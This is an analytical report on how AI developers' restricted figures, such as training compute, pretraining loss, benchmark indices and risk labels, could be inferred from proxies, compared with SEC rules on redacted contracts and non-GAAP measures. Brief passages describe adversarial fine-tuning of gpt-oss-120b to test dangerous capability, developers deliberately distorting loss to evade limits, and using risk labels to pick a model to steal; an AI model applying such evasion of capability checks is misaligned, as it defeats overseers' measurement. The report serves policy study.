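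*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That was more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Of the 2026 spending, $2.38 billion went to running Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

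A reader can convert the $5.93 billion into operations by assuming a price and a utilisation. At $4 per H100-hour, the money buys 1.48 billion chip-hours, which yield 1.6e27 FLOP at 30% utilisation. At $2 per hour and 45% utilisation, the total is 4.8e27 FLOP. The money would therefore be enough for 16 to 48 training runs of 1e26 FLOP each.

The total is a very poor guide to any one model's training compute. If a model's final training run took between 1% and 20% of the total, it could have used anywhere from 1.6e25 to 9.5e26 FLOP. The lower figure is less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the upper one is more than nine times the threshold in California's SB 53. The rest of the money pays for experiments, synthetic data and Claude's work inside the company. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Boston 25 News) reports that Anthropic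 had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) doing research and engineering by August 2026.

The price of an H100 is also only a rough stand-in. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and a dollar buys a different number of operations on each. Its filing gives neither the split between chips nor the total capacity in gigawatts. It does describe the main contracts for future compute, which Tom's Hardware lists by supplier:

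| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some capacity from 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimated) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 |
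| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

These contracts are more useful for tracking the company's computing capacity than for estimating the size of a model. The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's whole compute bill averaged about $1.5 billion a month. Even without knowing how many chips the money buys, a rival can tell that Anthropic's capacity is about to grow very quickly, but not whether Anthropic will use it for one enormous training run, for thousands of experiments or for customers.

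OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these numbers probably refer to the peak power of the computing equipment, without cooling, but it isn't sure whether they include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Either way, capacity roughly tripled each year. The number of operations OpenAI could run probably grew faster, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would require guessing both the price and the power consumption of Anthropic's chips.

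### Outsiders' estimates for Claude

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. According to IT之家, he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some took far less.

An outside forecast for the Claude models due in mid to late 2025 shows how such an overestimate can arise. It started from a new Amazon cluster equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Running that many chips for two to four months at 40% utilisation gives 5e26 to 1e27 FLOP. If the 2025 models used less than 1e26 FLOP, as most of the 2026 models did, the forecast was at least five to ten times too high. The arithmetic was sound and 40% is a normal assumption for utilisation, but the assumption that Anthropic would use the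 whole cluster for a single training run was weak. The recovery error for Llama 3.1 405B was much smaller because Meta published the model's chip-hours.

Cost was a more useful substitute when Anthropic gave it for a single model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic told Mollick in 2025 that it would not consider Sonnet a 1e26 FLOP model and that training it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, the same prices and utilisation as before give 5e24 to 4e25 FLOP. That whole range is below 1e26, so the two statements are consistent. Both came from Anthropic, though, and nobody outside the company has the true total to check them against.

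Other outsiders try to infer a model's size from what customers pay to use it. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses prices and the chips Amazon had available at the time to guess which Claude models share a pre-training run. If the guess is right, counting every release as a new run would overestimate Anthropic's training compute.

Prices are a weak guide to size, though, because markups change. Claude 3 Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 and $25, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, which lists the model's parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed. The lower price alone doesn't mean that the newer model is a third of the size. Anthropic's filing shows that it earned $1.14 for each dollar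 it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. Anyone who assumed the old markup would overestimate the cost of serving customers in 2026 by a factor of six.

McCandlish's statement is a limited test of all these methods because it gives only a ceiling. It covers "most" of the year's models but doesn't list the exceptions. Anthropic also had reasons to make it. Since June 2026 it has argued that regulators should lower the threshold for large developers from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP, and the argument is stronger if powerful models fall below the present threshold. A low figure also makes Anthropic look efficient. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains its models more efficiently, but he acknowledged he couldn't see other companies' training figures.

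A published ceiling on training compute can serve as a proxy for the exact figure. A regulation that barred Anthropic only from publishing each model's exact compute would still have allowed McCandlish to write that most of its models were below 1e26. His statement gave rivals the useful information that a developer can reach the frontier without a run of that size. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, but said the issue had become too important for the company to stay silent.

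Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same ceiling in a longer post that day and explained why compute had become a poor measure of capability. He argued that algorithms had improved so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI publication 机器之心. He added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. If he is right, a ban on publishing training compute would hide less about a model's capability than it would have a few years ago.

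### Pretraining loss as a proxy for capability

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed a different closely guarded figure, the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better.

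Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to act as an assistant. The tester gives the model a text that it has never seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ belongs to the last token. A perfect prediction has a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so lower is better. OpenAI calls the result log-perplexity and reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these values mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the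 test text was a fixed sample of the company's own code.

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as loss falls. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what they will be. He also names several weaknesses of the measure: developers use different test texts, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses improvements made after pre-training. Nobody knows how low loss can go, either, because part of any text is unpredictable. Near the lowest possible loss, a small fall could mean a large gain in ability.

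The second stage of training is mostly reinforcement learning, and loss does not depend on it, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, emphasizes. He tested the consequences by comparing loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家 and 机器之心 report these pairs:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
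|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores are 22 points apart. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and loss doesn't reflect that training. Loss is an even worse proxy for GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models although two of the others score higher, o3 by 12 points. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 benefited from a great deal of progress in later training.

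Loss looks much better as a proxy for Anthropic's models of 2026. The figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
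| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 pairs of these models, the model with the lower loss scores higher. The exception is the pair of Opus 5.5 and the August model, where Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher despite its higher loss. A straight line from Fable 5 to the November model predicts the other five scores to within 3.4 points. By contrast, the scores of the three Sonnets span more than 10 points at the same loss.

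So a reader can use loss to estimate capability within one developer's series, as long as the developer doesn't change its later training much. Seven models are too few to show how reliable this is. They also span only about half a year, when Anthropic was probably improving everything at once, in which case loss would track capability even if lower loss contributed little to the gains. thezvi raises this doubt about OpenAI's figures too. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while the rise in its models' scores on the Epoch index had not sped up as much. A reader who converted loss into capability at the earlier rate would have expected far more progress than the index showed.

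OpenAI published a loss of 0.732 for its latest internal model, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best released model. Anthropic had no index score for the internal model when Kaplan replied. Competitors could tell from the losses that OpenAI had a stronger base model than the one it was selling, but not how much better it would be at real work. Pachocki accepted that publishing the losses would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

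### Comparing loss between developers

One company's loss is hard to compare with another's. Anthropic's losses are near 0.24 and OpenAI's are near 0.75, but this doesn't mean Claude's base models are three times better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's post, reports that each company tests on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

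Loss per token is hard to compare across companies, partly because they split text into tokens differently. Longer tokens contain more text to predict, which raises the loss per token. The usual correction is to convert the loss into bits per byte by dividing it by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and then by the average number of bytes in a token. A loss of 0.80 becomes 0.29 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes, and 0.38 if they average three. OpenAI changed its method of splitting text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published curve may not correct for this.

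Microsoft avoided these problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private data, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a loss of 0.819, as thezvi recounts. The two companies split text into tokens the same way, so their numbers are directly comparable, and Microsoft put its model in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case. Without a shared test, competitors can use a published loss mainly to judge how fast a company is improving.

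A company could also distort its loss. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan argues that a developer facing a limit on loss could make its models look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how training slows down near the end, add other training goals, or leave the test data in a format that the model handles badly. None of these has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering an index score is harder, because the developer has to make a worse product or lie about the results.

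Kaplan was discussing limits on development, but the freedom to choose the test text also matters for disclosure. Under a ban on capability scores, a developer could make its model look strong by choosing a text that the model predicts unusually well. Readers could not easily notice this, because the text would have to stay private to remain a fair test. They could still compare several models from the same developer if it tested them all on the same text.

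Anthropic published its curve only after others had asked for it. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI, and Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic by name. Mowshowitz also thought that securities law might prevent Anthropic from answering. The company had listed its shares on November 19 and was in a quiet period until December 14, during which a newly listed company limits its public statements. Investors might also have asked why the S-1 didn't contain the figure. Kaplan published it on December 4 anyway, so either the legal risk was smaller than Mowshowitz feared or Anthropic accepted it. If Anthropic had published only the index scores for the remaining ten days, readers couldn't have told whether it was withholding the curve out of legal caution or ordinary secrecy, and so whether the scores were a substitute.

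### Benchmark indices and risk labels

Developers are more willing to publish test results than loss or compute, and outsiders can test released models. An index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* would be an obvious proxy if a regulator barred a single benchmark score. Suppose a simple index averages ten tests and a model scores 80 overall. If the developer publishes nine scores that add up to 730, the missing one must be 70. Epoch AI's index uses a statistical model rather than a simple average, so a reader could only estimate the missing score.

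The same name can also cover different measurements. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in Epoch AI's method that estimates uncertainty better. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, and tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, according to 机器之心. On that version, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, a gap small enough that the difference in configuration might explain it.

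Some capability figures are so uncertain that a proxy could hardly be less accurate. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model can complete. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tasks gave little evidence of where its abilities ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. If a regulator barred publication of the 12-hour figure, a reader who estimated 24 hours from other benchmarks would have a recovery error of 2, but the estimate would still be well within METR's interval.

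Public scores can reveal things about training that a developer never announced. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer, looks at when each company's scores on the Epoch index began to rise faster. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The writer suggests that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. But many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to Claude's help with research. The index can't separate the two explanations, so a competitor could learn from it roughly when something changed at Anthropic, but not what changed.

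METR, which has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes in a later post, suspected that the full report also contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he said he had no inside information.

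Anthropic also publishes the share of its model research and development that Claude leads. Boston 25 News reports that this share rose from zero in February to 26% in August 2026. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a general instruction, under human supervision. The share is a rough measure of capability for models that the public can't test, but it also depends on which tasks Anthropic's staff choose to give Claude. Anthropic has asked other developers to publish similar numbers using a public method, which would make comparison easier.

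Risk labels are even coarser. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sorts models by whether they reach a "High" or "Critical" level in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a safety report on the freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, describes training the model to be as harmful as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it still did not reach High. Readers learn that the model is below that level, but not how far below.

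A thief can learn most of what he needs from a label, even without numbers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that preliminary evidence suggested Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Nobody could have used that announcement to rank Astra against a similar model from Anthropic or to estimate its score on any benchmark. But anyone looking for the best model to steal for hacking could learn from it, before Astra's release, which model OpenAI considered most dangerous.

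## Redacted contracts: do companies say more elsewhere when they hide terms?

Most AI developers that keep their training compute secret never had a duty to publish it. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish their important contracts, but they may black out commercially sensitive terms. Accounting researchers have used these redactions to study whether companies that hide one kind of information publish more of another. Their research can show whether companies tend to fill the gap with other disclosures, though this isn't substitution in the strict sense, because the law allows companies to withhold the terms without requiring them to.

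### What companies may black out

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally requires a company to file every material contract (one important to investors) that it signed in the past two years or has yet to complete. The SEC's 1997 guide to redaction, *Division of Corporation Finance Staff Legal Bulletin No. 1 (with Addendum)*, lists prices, technical specifications and milestone payments (sums due when a project reaches an agreed stage) among the terms that companies typically want to hide.

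For many years a company that wanted to hide terms in a contract had to ask the SEC for permission, identify the exact text and give legal grounds. The SEC handled about 540 such requests in 1992 and more than 1,000 in 1996. The SEC's *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* (2019) let companies redact without asking first. They must still state on the contract's first page that they have left something out, and mark each gap with brackets. SEC staff can later ask for the full text and tell the company to file the contract again with some or all of the terms restored.

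The legal test has two parts. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), the hidden information must not be material, and the company must customarily and actually treat it as private or confidential. Troutman (2020), another law firm, explains that the second part of the 2019 test was instead whether publication would harm the company competitively.

Companies could not redact a term and publish it elsewhere. Under the 1997 guide, the SEC would refuse confidentiality if the company had disclosed the term in a press release, to an analyst or in an open filing with another regulator. The company could still announce the contract in general terms. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) replaced that guide, but the current test probably has a similar effect, because a company that publishes a price can hardly claim to treat it as private.

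Some readers could see the redacted terms themselves, so they didn't need a proxy. The SEC warned in 1997 that companies sometimes deleted a price from one part of a document but left it in another, or marked paper copies so lightly that the text showed through.

### A model of details and totals

Heinle, Samuels and Taylor (2023), in *Disclosure Substitution*, present a simple model of a manager who decides what to reveal. The law requires a detailed disclosure, such as a financial statement with separate items, but the manager can withhold some details. The manager can also volunteer an aggregate disclosure, such as a forecast of total earnings. Each disclosure can hurt the company in a different way. Details may help competitors, for example, while a wrong forecast may lead to lawsuits.

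Hiding contract details makes a forecast more valuable. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million, $30 million and $20 million from three contracts. If investors can work out all three amounts from its filings, a forecast of $100 million adds nothing to what they know and isn't worth its cost. If the company blacks out the terms of the two larger contracts, investors can work out only the $20 million. They may then pay less for the shares because they can't tell what the company will earn. A forecast would remove their uncertainty about the total, so it is more likely to be worth its cost to the company.

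A competitor who reads both documents learns that the two hidden contracts will earn $80 million together, but not how much each will earn. A total conceals the individual values only if at least two of them are unknown. If the company had hidden only one contract, the competitor could have found its value by subtraction, just as a reader of Meta's model card could work out the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B.

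This argument depends on the costs being separate. If a forecast helped competitors as much as the hidden terms would, the company would have the same reason to withhold both. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, on Wharton's *Delphine Samuels* page, the model also shows conditions under which the two kinds of disclosure are not substitutes.

The model also gives a reason to expect more substitution under a legal ban than under the voluntary secrecy of AI developers. Under a ban, a developer would face a penalty for publishing the barred figure but not for publishing a proxy, unless the rule covered proxies too. This is an inference from a theory about financial reporting, and it would be weaker for a developer that also wanted to keep the information from its competitors.

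### What companies did when they redacted

Heinle and colleagues tested their prediction on filings in which the SEC allowed redaction. In one such filing, an aircraft purchase agreement, American Airlines blacked out details of the planes, their delivery, their price and the payments. The online supplement to the paper covers 27,401 firm-years, each of which is one company in one financial year. Companies filed at least one redacted document in 2,521 of them, or about 9%. Those that redacted more also tended to say more elsewhere:

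| Redacted filings in the year | Firm-years | Share with a management forecast | Average press releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,880 | 50% | 23.6 |
| One | 1,724 | 59% | 25.6 |
| Two | 538 | 59% | 27.5 |
| Three | 176 | 64% | 32.1 |
| Four or more | 83 | 72% | 32.3 |

The last group has only 83 firm-years. Even if these were independent of each other, the 72% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The larger problem is that companies that redact may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how much they publish. Big companies, for instance, might sign more contracts and have more staff to write press releases.

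Heinle and colleagues used regressions to account for some of these differences. The first simply compares firm-years with and without a redaction. The second accounts for measured characteristics of the company, its industry and the year. The third accounts for the company itself instead of its industry, so it compares how much the same company publishes in years when it redacts and in years when it doesn't.

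| What the regression accounts for | Increase in the chance of a forecast | Extra press releases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10 percentage points | 3.1 |
| Company characteristics, industry and year | 8 percentage points | 2.1 |
| Company characteristics, the company itself and year | 3 percentage points | 0.8 |

Most of the original gap therefore comes from lasting differences between companies. The remaining 3 points are unlikely to be due to chance, and Heinle and colleagues describe their evidence as strong, but the effect is modest given that about half of all firm-years have a forecast. Redaction alone is also a poor predictor of forecasting, explaining only 0.3% of the variation. The third regression explains about 80%, mainly because companies that forecast in one year tend to do so in others.

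The order of events fits the theory, since companies were also about 3 percentage points more likely to issue an earnings forecast in the 12 months after a redacted filing, again compared with their own behaviour at other times. When the supplement compares disclosures by the same company within the same year, an additional earnings forecast is about 1 percentage point more likely within 90 days of a redacted filing. In a related test, a redaction multiplied the odds of an additional forecast by about 2.4. Both results can hold if such forecasts are rare, because a large relative increase in a rare event adds few events.

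None of this proves that redaction caused the extra disclosure. Companies choose whether to redact and what else to disclose, and a big new deal could affect both choices. A company that signs four important contracts in a year has four documents it might redact and four pieces of news to announce. Comparing that year with the company's quieter years doesn't solve this problem, because the quieter years have fewer deals. Looking at a short period within one year helps more, but a company might issue a forecast after a deal because the deal changed its prospects, whether or not it hid the price.

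A rule change that made redaction easier for only some companies would give better evidence. The 2019 reform made it easier for listed companies in general, so there is no obvious comparison group. Two commenters had warned the SEC that companies would hide more if they no longer had to ask permission. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that companies redacted more often after the reform. Some of the new redactions may have been legitimate ones that companies had previously thought not worth the paperwork. The study looks at how redaction affected share trading, so it doesn't show whether companies also issued more forecasts.

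### Whether the extra disclosure fills the gap

Investors may learn little about a company's hidden terms from a forecast. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2022), in *Does Voluntary Non-earnings Disclosure Substitute for Redacted Proprietary Contract Information?*, also found that companies publish more earnings and non-earnings news when they redact contracts. But investors in these companies faced more uncertainty, and some had a larger information advantage over others. Only non-earnings news in Form 8-Ks, which companies file when something important happens between their regular reports, reduced these problems.

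This finding challenges the usual assumption that companies make up for hidden information with earnings forecasts. Barth and colleagues suggest that forecasts may not be specific enough. For example, a small drug company might license a medicine to a larger one and black out the payment it will receive if regulators approve the drug in five years. A forecast of next year's earnings doesn't cover that payment. Investors who read that the drug has entered its final trial at least learn that the payment has become more likely, although they still don't know its size. The results apply particularly to research and licence contracts, which are more likely to contain secrets that also matter to investors.

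In both studies, redaction and extra disclosure go together, but the studies differ on whether an earnings forecast replaces what the company hid. Heinle and colleagues' model explains why a manager would offer a total, but a manager can gain from doing so even if the total provides only some of the information investors want. Barth and colleagues' measures come closer to what investors learned. Their weakness is that companies with research contracts are probably harder to value whether or not they redact.

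Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, studied redactions from the period when companies still needed permission to redact, and found signs that investors were left with less information. Share dealers charge a spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices, partly to protect themselves from customers who know more than they do. That part of the spread was larger when companies redacted. Market depth (how many shares people can trade without moving the price much) was lower, and a smaller fraction of the company's stock changed hands. If companies had fully replaced the hidden information elsewhere, redaction should not have had these effects.

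The companies were not a random sample, though. Verrecchia and Weber found that companies were more likely to redact when they were making losses or faced strong competition, and either could make dealers cautious even without redaction. Companies were less likely to redact when they issued long-term debt, possibly because secrecy hurts a company more when it needs to persuade lenders.

Thompson and colleagues found similar signs in more recent filings. Share prices took longer to absorb new information after a redacted contract than after an unredacted one, and insiders such as executives traded more. After the 2019 reform, the difference in insider trading grew, but the difference in how quickly prices adjusted did not. They conclude that at least some redacted terms matter to investors, although the law allows companies to hide only immaterial ones. They also consider the legal test they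 studied contradictory, because a term that would hurt the company if competitors saw it probably matters to its shareholders too.

A company can therefore publish more without replacing the information it hid. A disclosure is equivalent to a hidden figure only if a reader can work out the figure from it with little error. Counts of forecasts and press releases don't measure this error. Spreads and trading volumes don't either, because they can show that investors are less uncertain about a company's value but not whether anyone could calculate the redacted price.

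In the example of the three contracts, the forecast gives investors the total they wanted without revealing the details of each contract to competitors. If a regulator had allowed the redaction to keep prices from competitors, the extra forecast would not undermine that purpose. But a similar total could defeat a ban on publishing an AI figure if competitors wanted the total. For example, a developer barred from publishing the compute used in each stage of training could publish the sum of all stages, which would hide the split but reveal the scale of the project.

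The volume of disclosure is an equally poor guide to how much AI developers reveal about a restricted figure. A developer barred from publishing its training compute might issue 20 extra press releases about customers and product features, and readers would learn almost nothing about the compute. Another could reveal far more by adding one line to a model card that gives the chip type, number format and chip-hours.

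## Profit measures and oil reserves: figures restricted by the US securities regulator

The SEC lets companies black out contract terms, but it restricts how they publish some other numbers. Companies may publish profit figures calculated by their own methods if they meet certain conditions. For about 30 years, the SEC also kept oil companies from putting their less certain reserve estimates in official filings, although they could publish the same estimates on their websites. Some record exists of how companies responded to both rules.

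### The conditions on company-defined profit

An American listed company has to calculate its profit under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the country's standard accounting rules. Many companies also publish a profit figure that leaves out costs they consider unusual, such as the cost of closing a factory. A figure like this, which a company calculates by its own method, is called a non-GAAP measure. It may be a better guide to next year's profit if the costs don't recur, but it makes the company look more profitable than it is if they do.

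The SEC warned companies about misleading non-GAAP measures in December 2001. A month later it brought a case against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts over an earnings release that highlighted such a measure. The shares fell by about 10% relative to the market that day, according to Kolev, Marquardt and McVay's *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (2008). Congress then ordered the SEC to write permanent rules, which appear in *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003).

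One of them, Regulation G, covers nearly all public statements by a listed company, including conference calls. A company that publishes a non-GAAP measure must also publish the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which lists the amounts that separate the two. Kolev and colleagues give an example of a company that earns $0.20 per share under GAAP and reports $0.25 by its own method. If the difference came from a factory closure and from writing down the value of past acquisitions, the reconciliation might look like this:

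| Item | Per share |
|---|---|
| Earnings under GAAP | $0.20 |
| Add back: cost of closing a factory | $0.03 |
| Add back: write-down of past acquisitions | $0.02 |
| Adjusted earnings | $0.25 |

An investor who saw only the $0.25 and took it for the GAAP figure would be off by a factor of 1.25. The reconciliation prevents that error, and an investor who accepts the factory closure as a one-off but not the write-down can use it to calculate $0.23. The SEC expected the reconciliation to cost companies very little, estimating that it would take a junior accountant half an hour about six times a year.

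Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general disclosure rules, adds stricter conditions for official filings. Earnings releases, in which companies announce their quarterly results, fall in between:

| Where the company publishes the measure | GAAP figure and reconciliation | GAAP figure at least as prominent | Reasons why the measure is useful | Outright bans on some measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
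| Annual and quarterly reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earnings releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other public statements | Yes | No | No | No |

The bans in the last column are narrow. In a filing, a company can't remove a cost as "non-recurring" if a similar cost arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two. When it reports a measure of its liquidity (its ability to pay its bills), it can't leave out costs that it must pay in cash. It can't put its own measures into the formal financial statements or give those measures names that readers could confuse with GAAP terms. The SEC also proposed banning non-GAAP figures per share, but dropped the proposal after commenters objected that investors would lose useful information.

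The SEC exempted one measure, EBITDA, from the ban on leaving out cash costs, citing the measure's "wide and recognized existing use". EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (the gradual write-down of assets). Companies still have to reconcile it to a GAAP figure.

Regulation G does not cover operating statistics such as unit sales, employees or subscribers. A streaming company can therefore announce that it has 10 million subscribers without a reconciliation. Anyone who knows that each subscriber pays $20 a month can work out that annual subscription revenue is about $2.4 billion. The SEC deliberately left these statistics out because they are not alternative versions of a GAAP figure. But a rule written this way can't stop a company from publishing a different kind of proxy. A rule on training compute that covered only FLOP totals would likewise let a company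 publish its chip-hours.

### Equal prominence and misleading measures

SEC staff explain the rules in published questions and answers, which have less legal force than the rules. The staff's first set on this subject, in 2003, carried a notice that the answers were not rules and that the SEC had neither approved nor disapproved them. Companies still have good reason to follow the answers, because the same staff review their filings.

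The staff interpret "equal or greater prominence" partly as a matter of layout. For example, a company that puts its own version of earnings per share in the headline of an earnings release must put the GAAP figure there too, and put it first. The staff have applied this even to ratios, according to Mondaq's *Updated Non-GAAP Guidance*, telling a company that showed adjusted EBITDA as a percentage of sales to show net income as a percentage of sales before it.

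In May 2016 the staff listed layouts they would object to. One was a full non-GAAP income statement, which restates revenue, costs and profit using the company's own adjustments. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Updates Guidance on Non-GAAP Financial Measures* says the staff had long disapproved of these statements, and the prominence rule gave them a way to enforce that view. In December 2022 the staff added charts, tables and graphs to the list, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *SEC Publishes New Non-GAAP C&DIs* (2022), so a company that graphs its adjusted profit needs an equally prominent graph of its GAAP profit.

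In the 2022 guidance, the staff also went beyond layout and said that a measure could mislead investors if it leaves out normal, recurring cash costs of running the business. According to Kramer Levin's *SEC Updates Guidance for Non GAAP Disclosures*, a cost can count as recurring even if it arises only occasionally and irregularly. LexBlog's *SEC Updates Non-GAAP Financial Measures Guidance* (2023) reproduces a staff answer that some measures could mislead investors however thoroughly the company explains them. So a reconciliation doesn't make every figure acceptable, even though it lets a careful reader undo the adjustments. The staff's answer makes more sense if many investors read only the headline figure.

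### What companies did after 2003

Companies became more cautious at first. *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures* (Heflin and Hsu, 2008) found that companies excluded costs from profit slightly less often after the rules took effect, and excluded smaller amounts. They were also a little less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts with the earnings they disclosed. According to Kolev and colleagues, a study by Marques found a clear drop in non-GAAP reporting in the press releases of 361 large companies between 2001 and 2003.

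Some of the companies that cut back had probably been using these measures honestly. Jo and Yang (2020), in *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures*, summarize Heflin and Hsu as finding that the rules discouraged companies that wanted to show their lasting earnings as well as those that wanted to look better. Black and Christensen, in *Policy implications of research on non-GAAP reporting*, report that non-GAAP disclosure later rose to an all-time high. They think the staff's guidance may have gone too far and want the SEC to relax its enforcement slightly.

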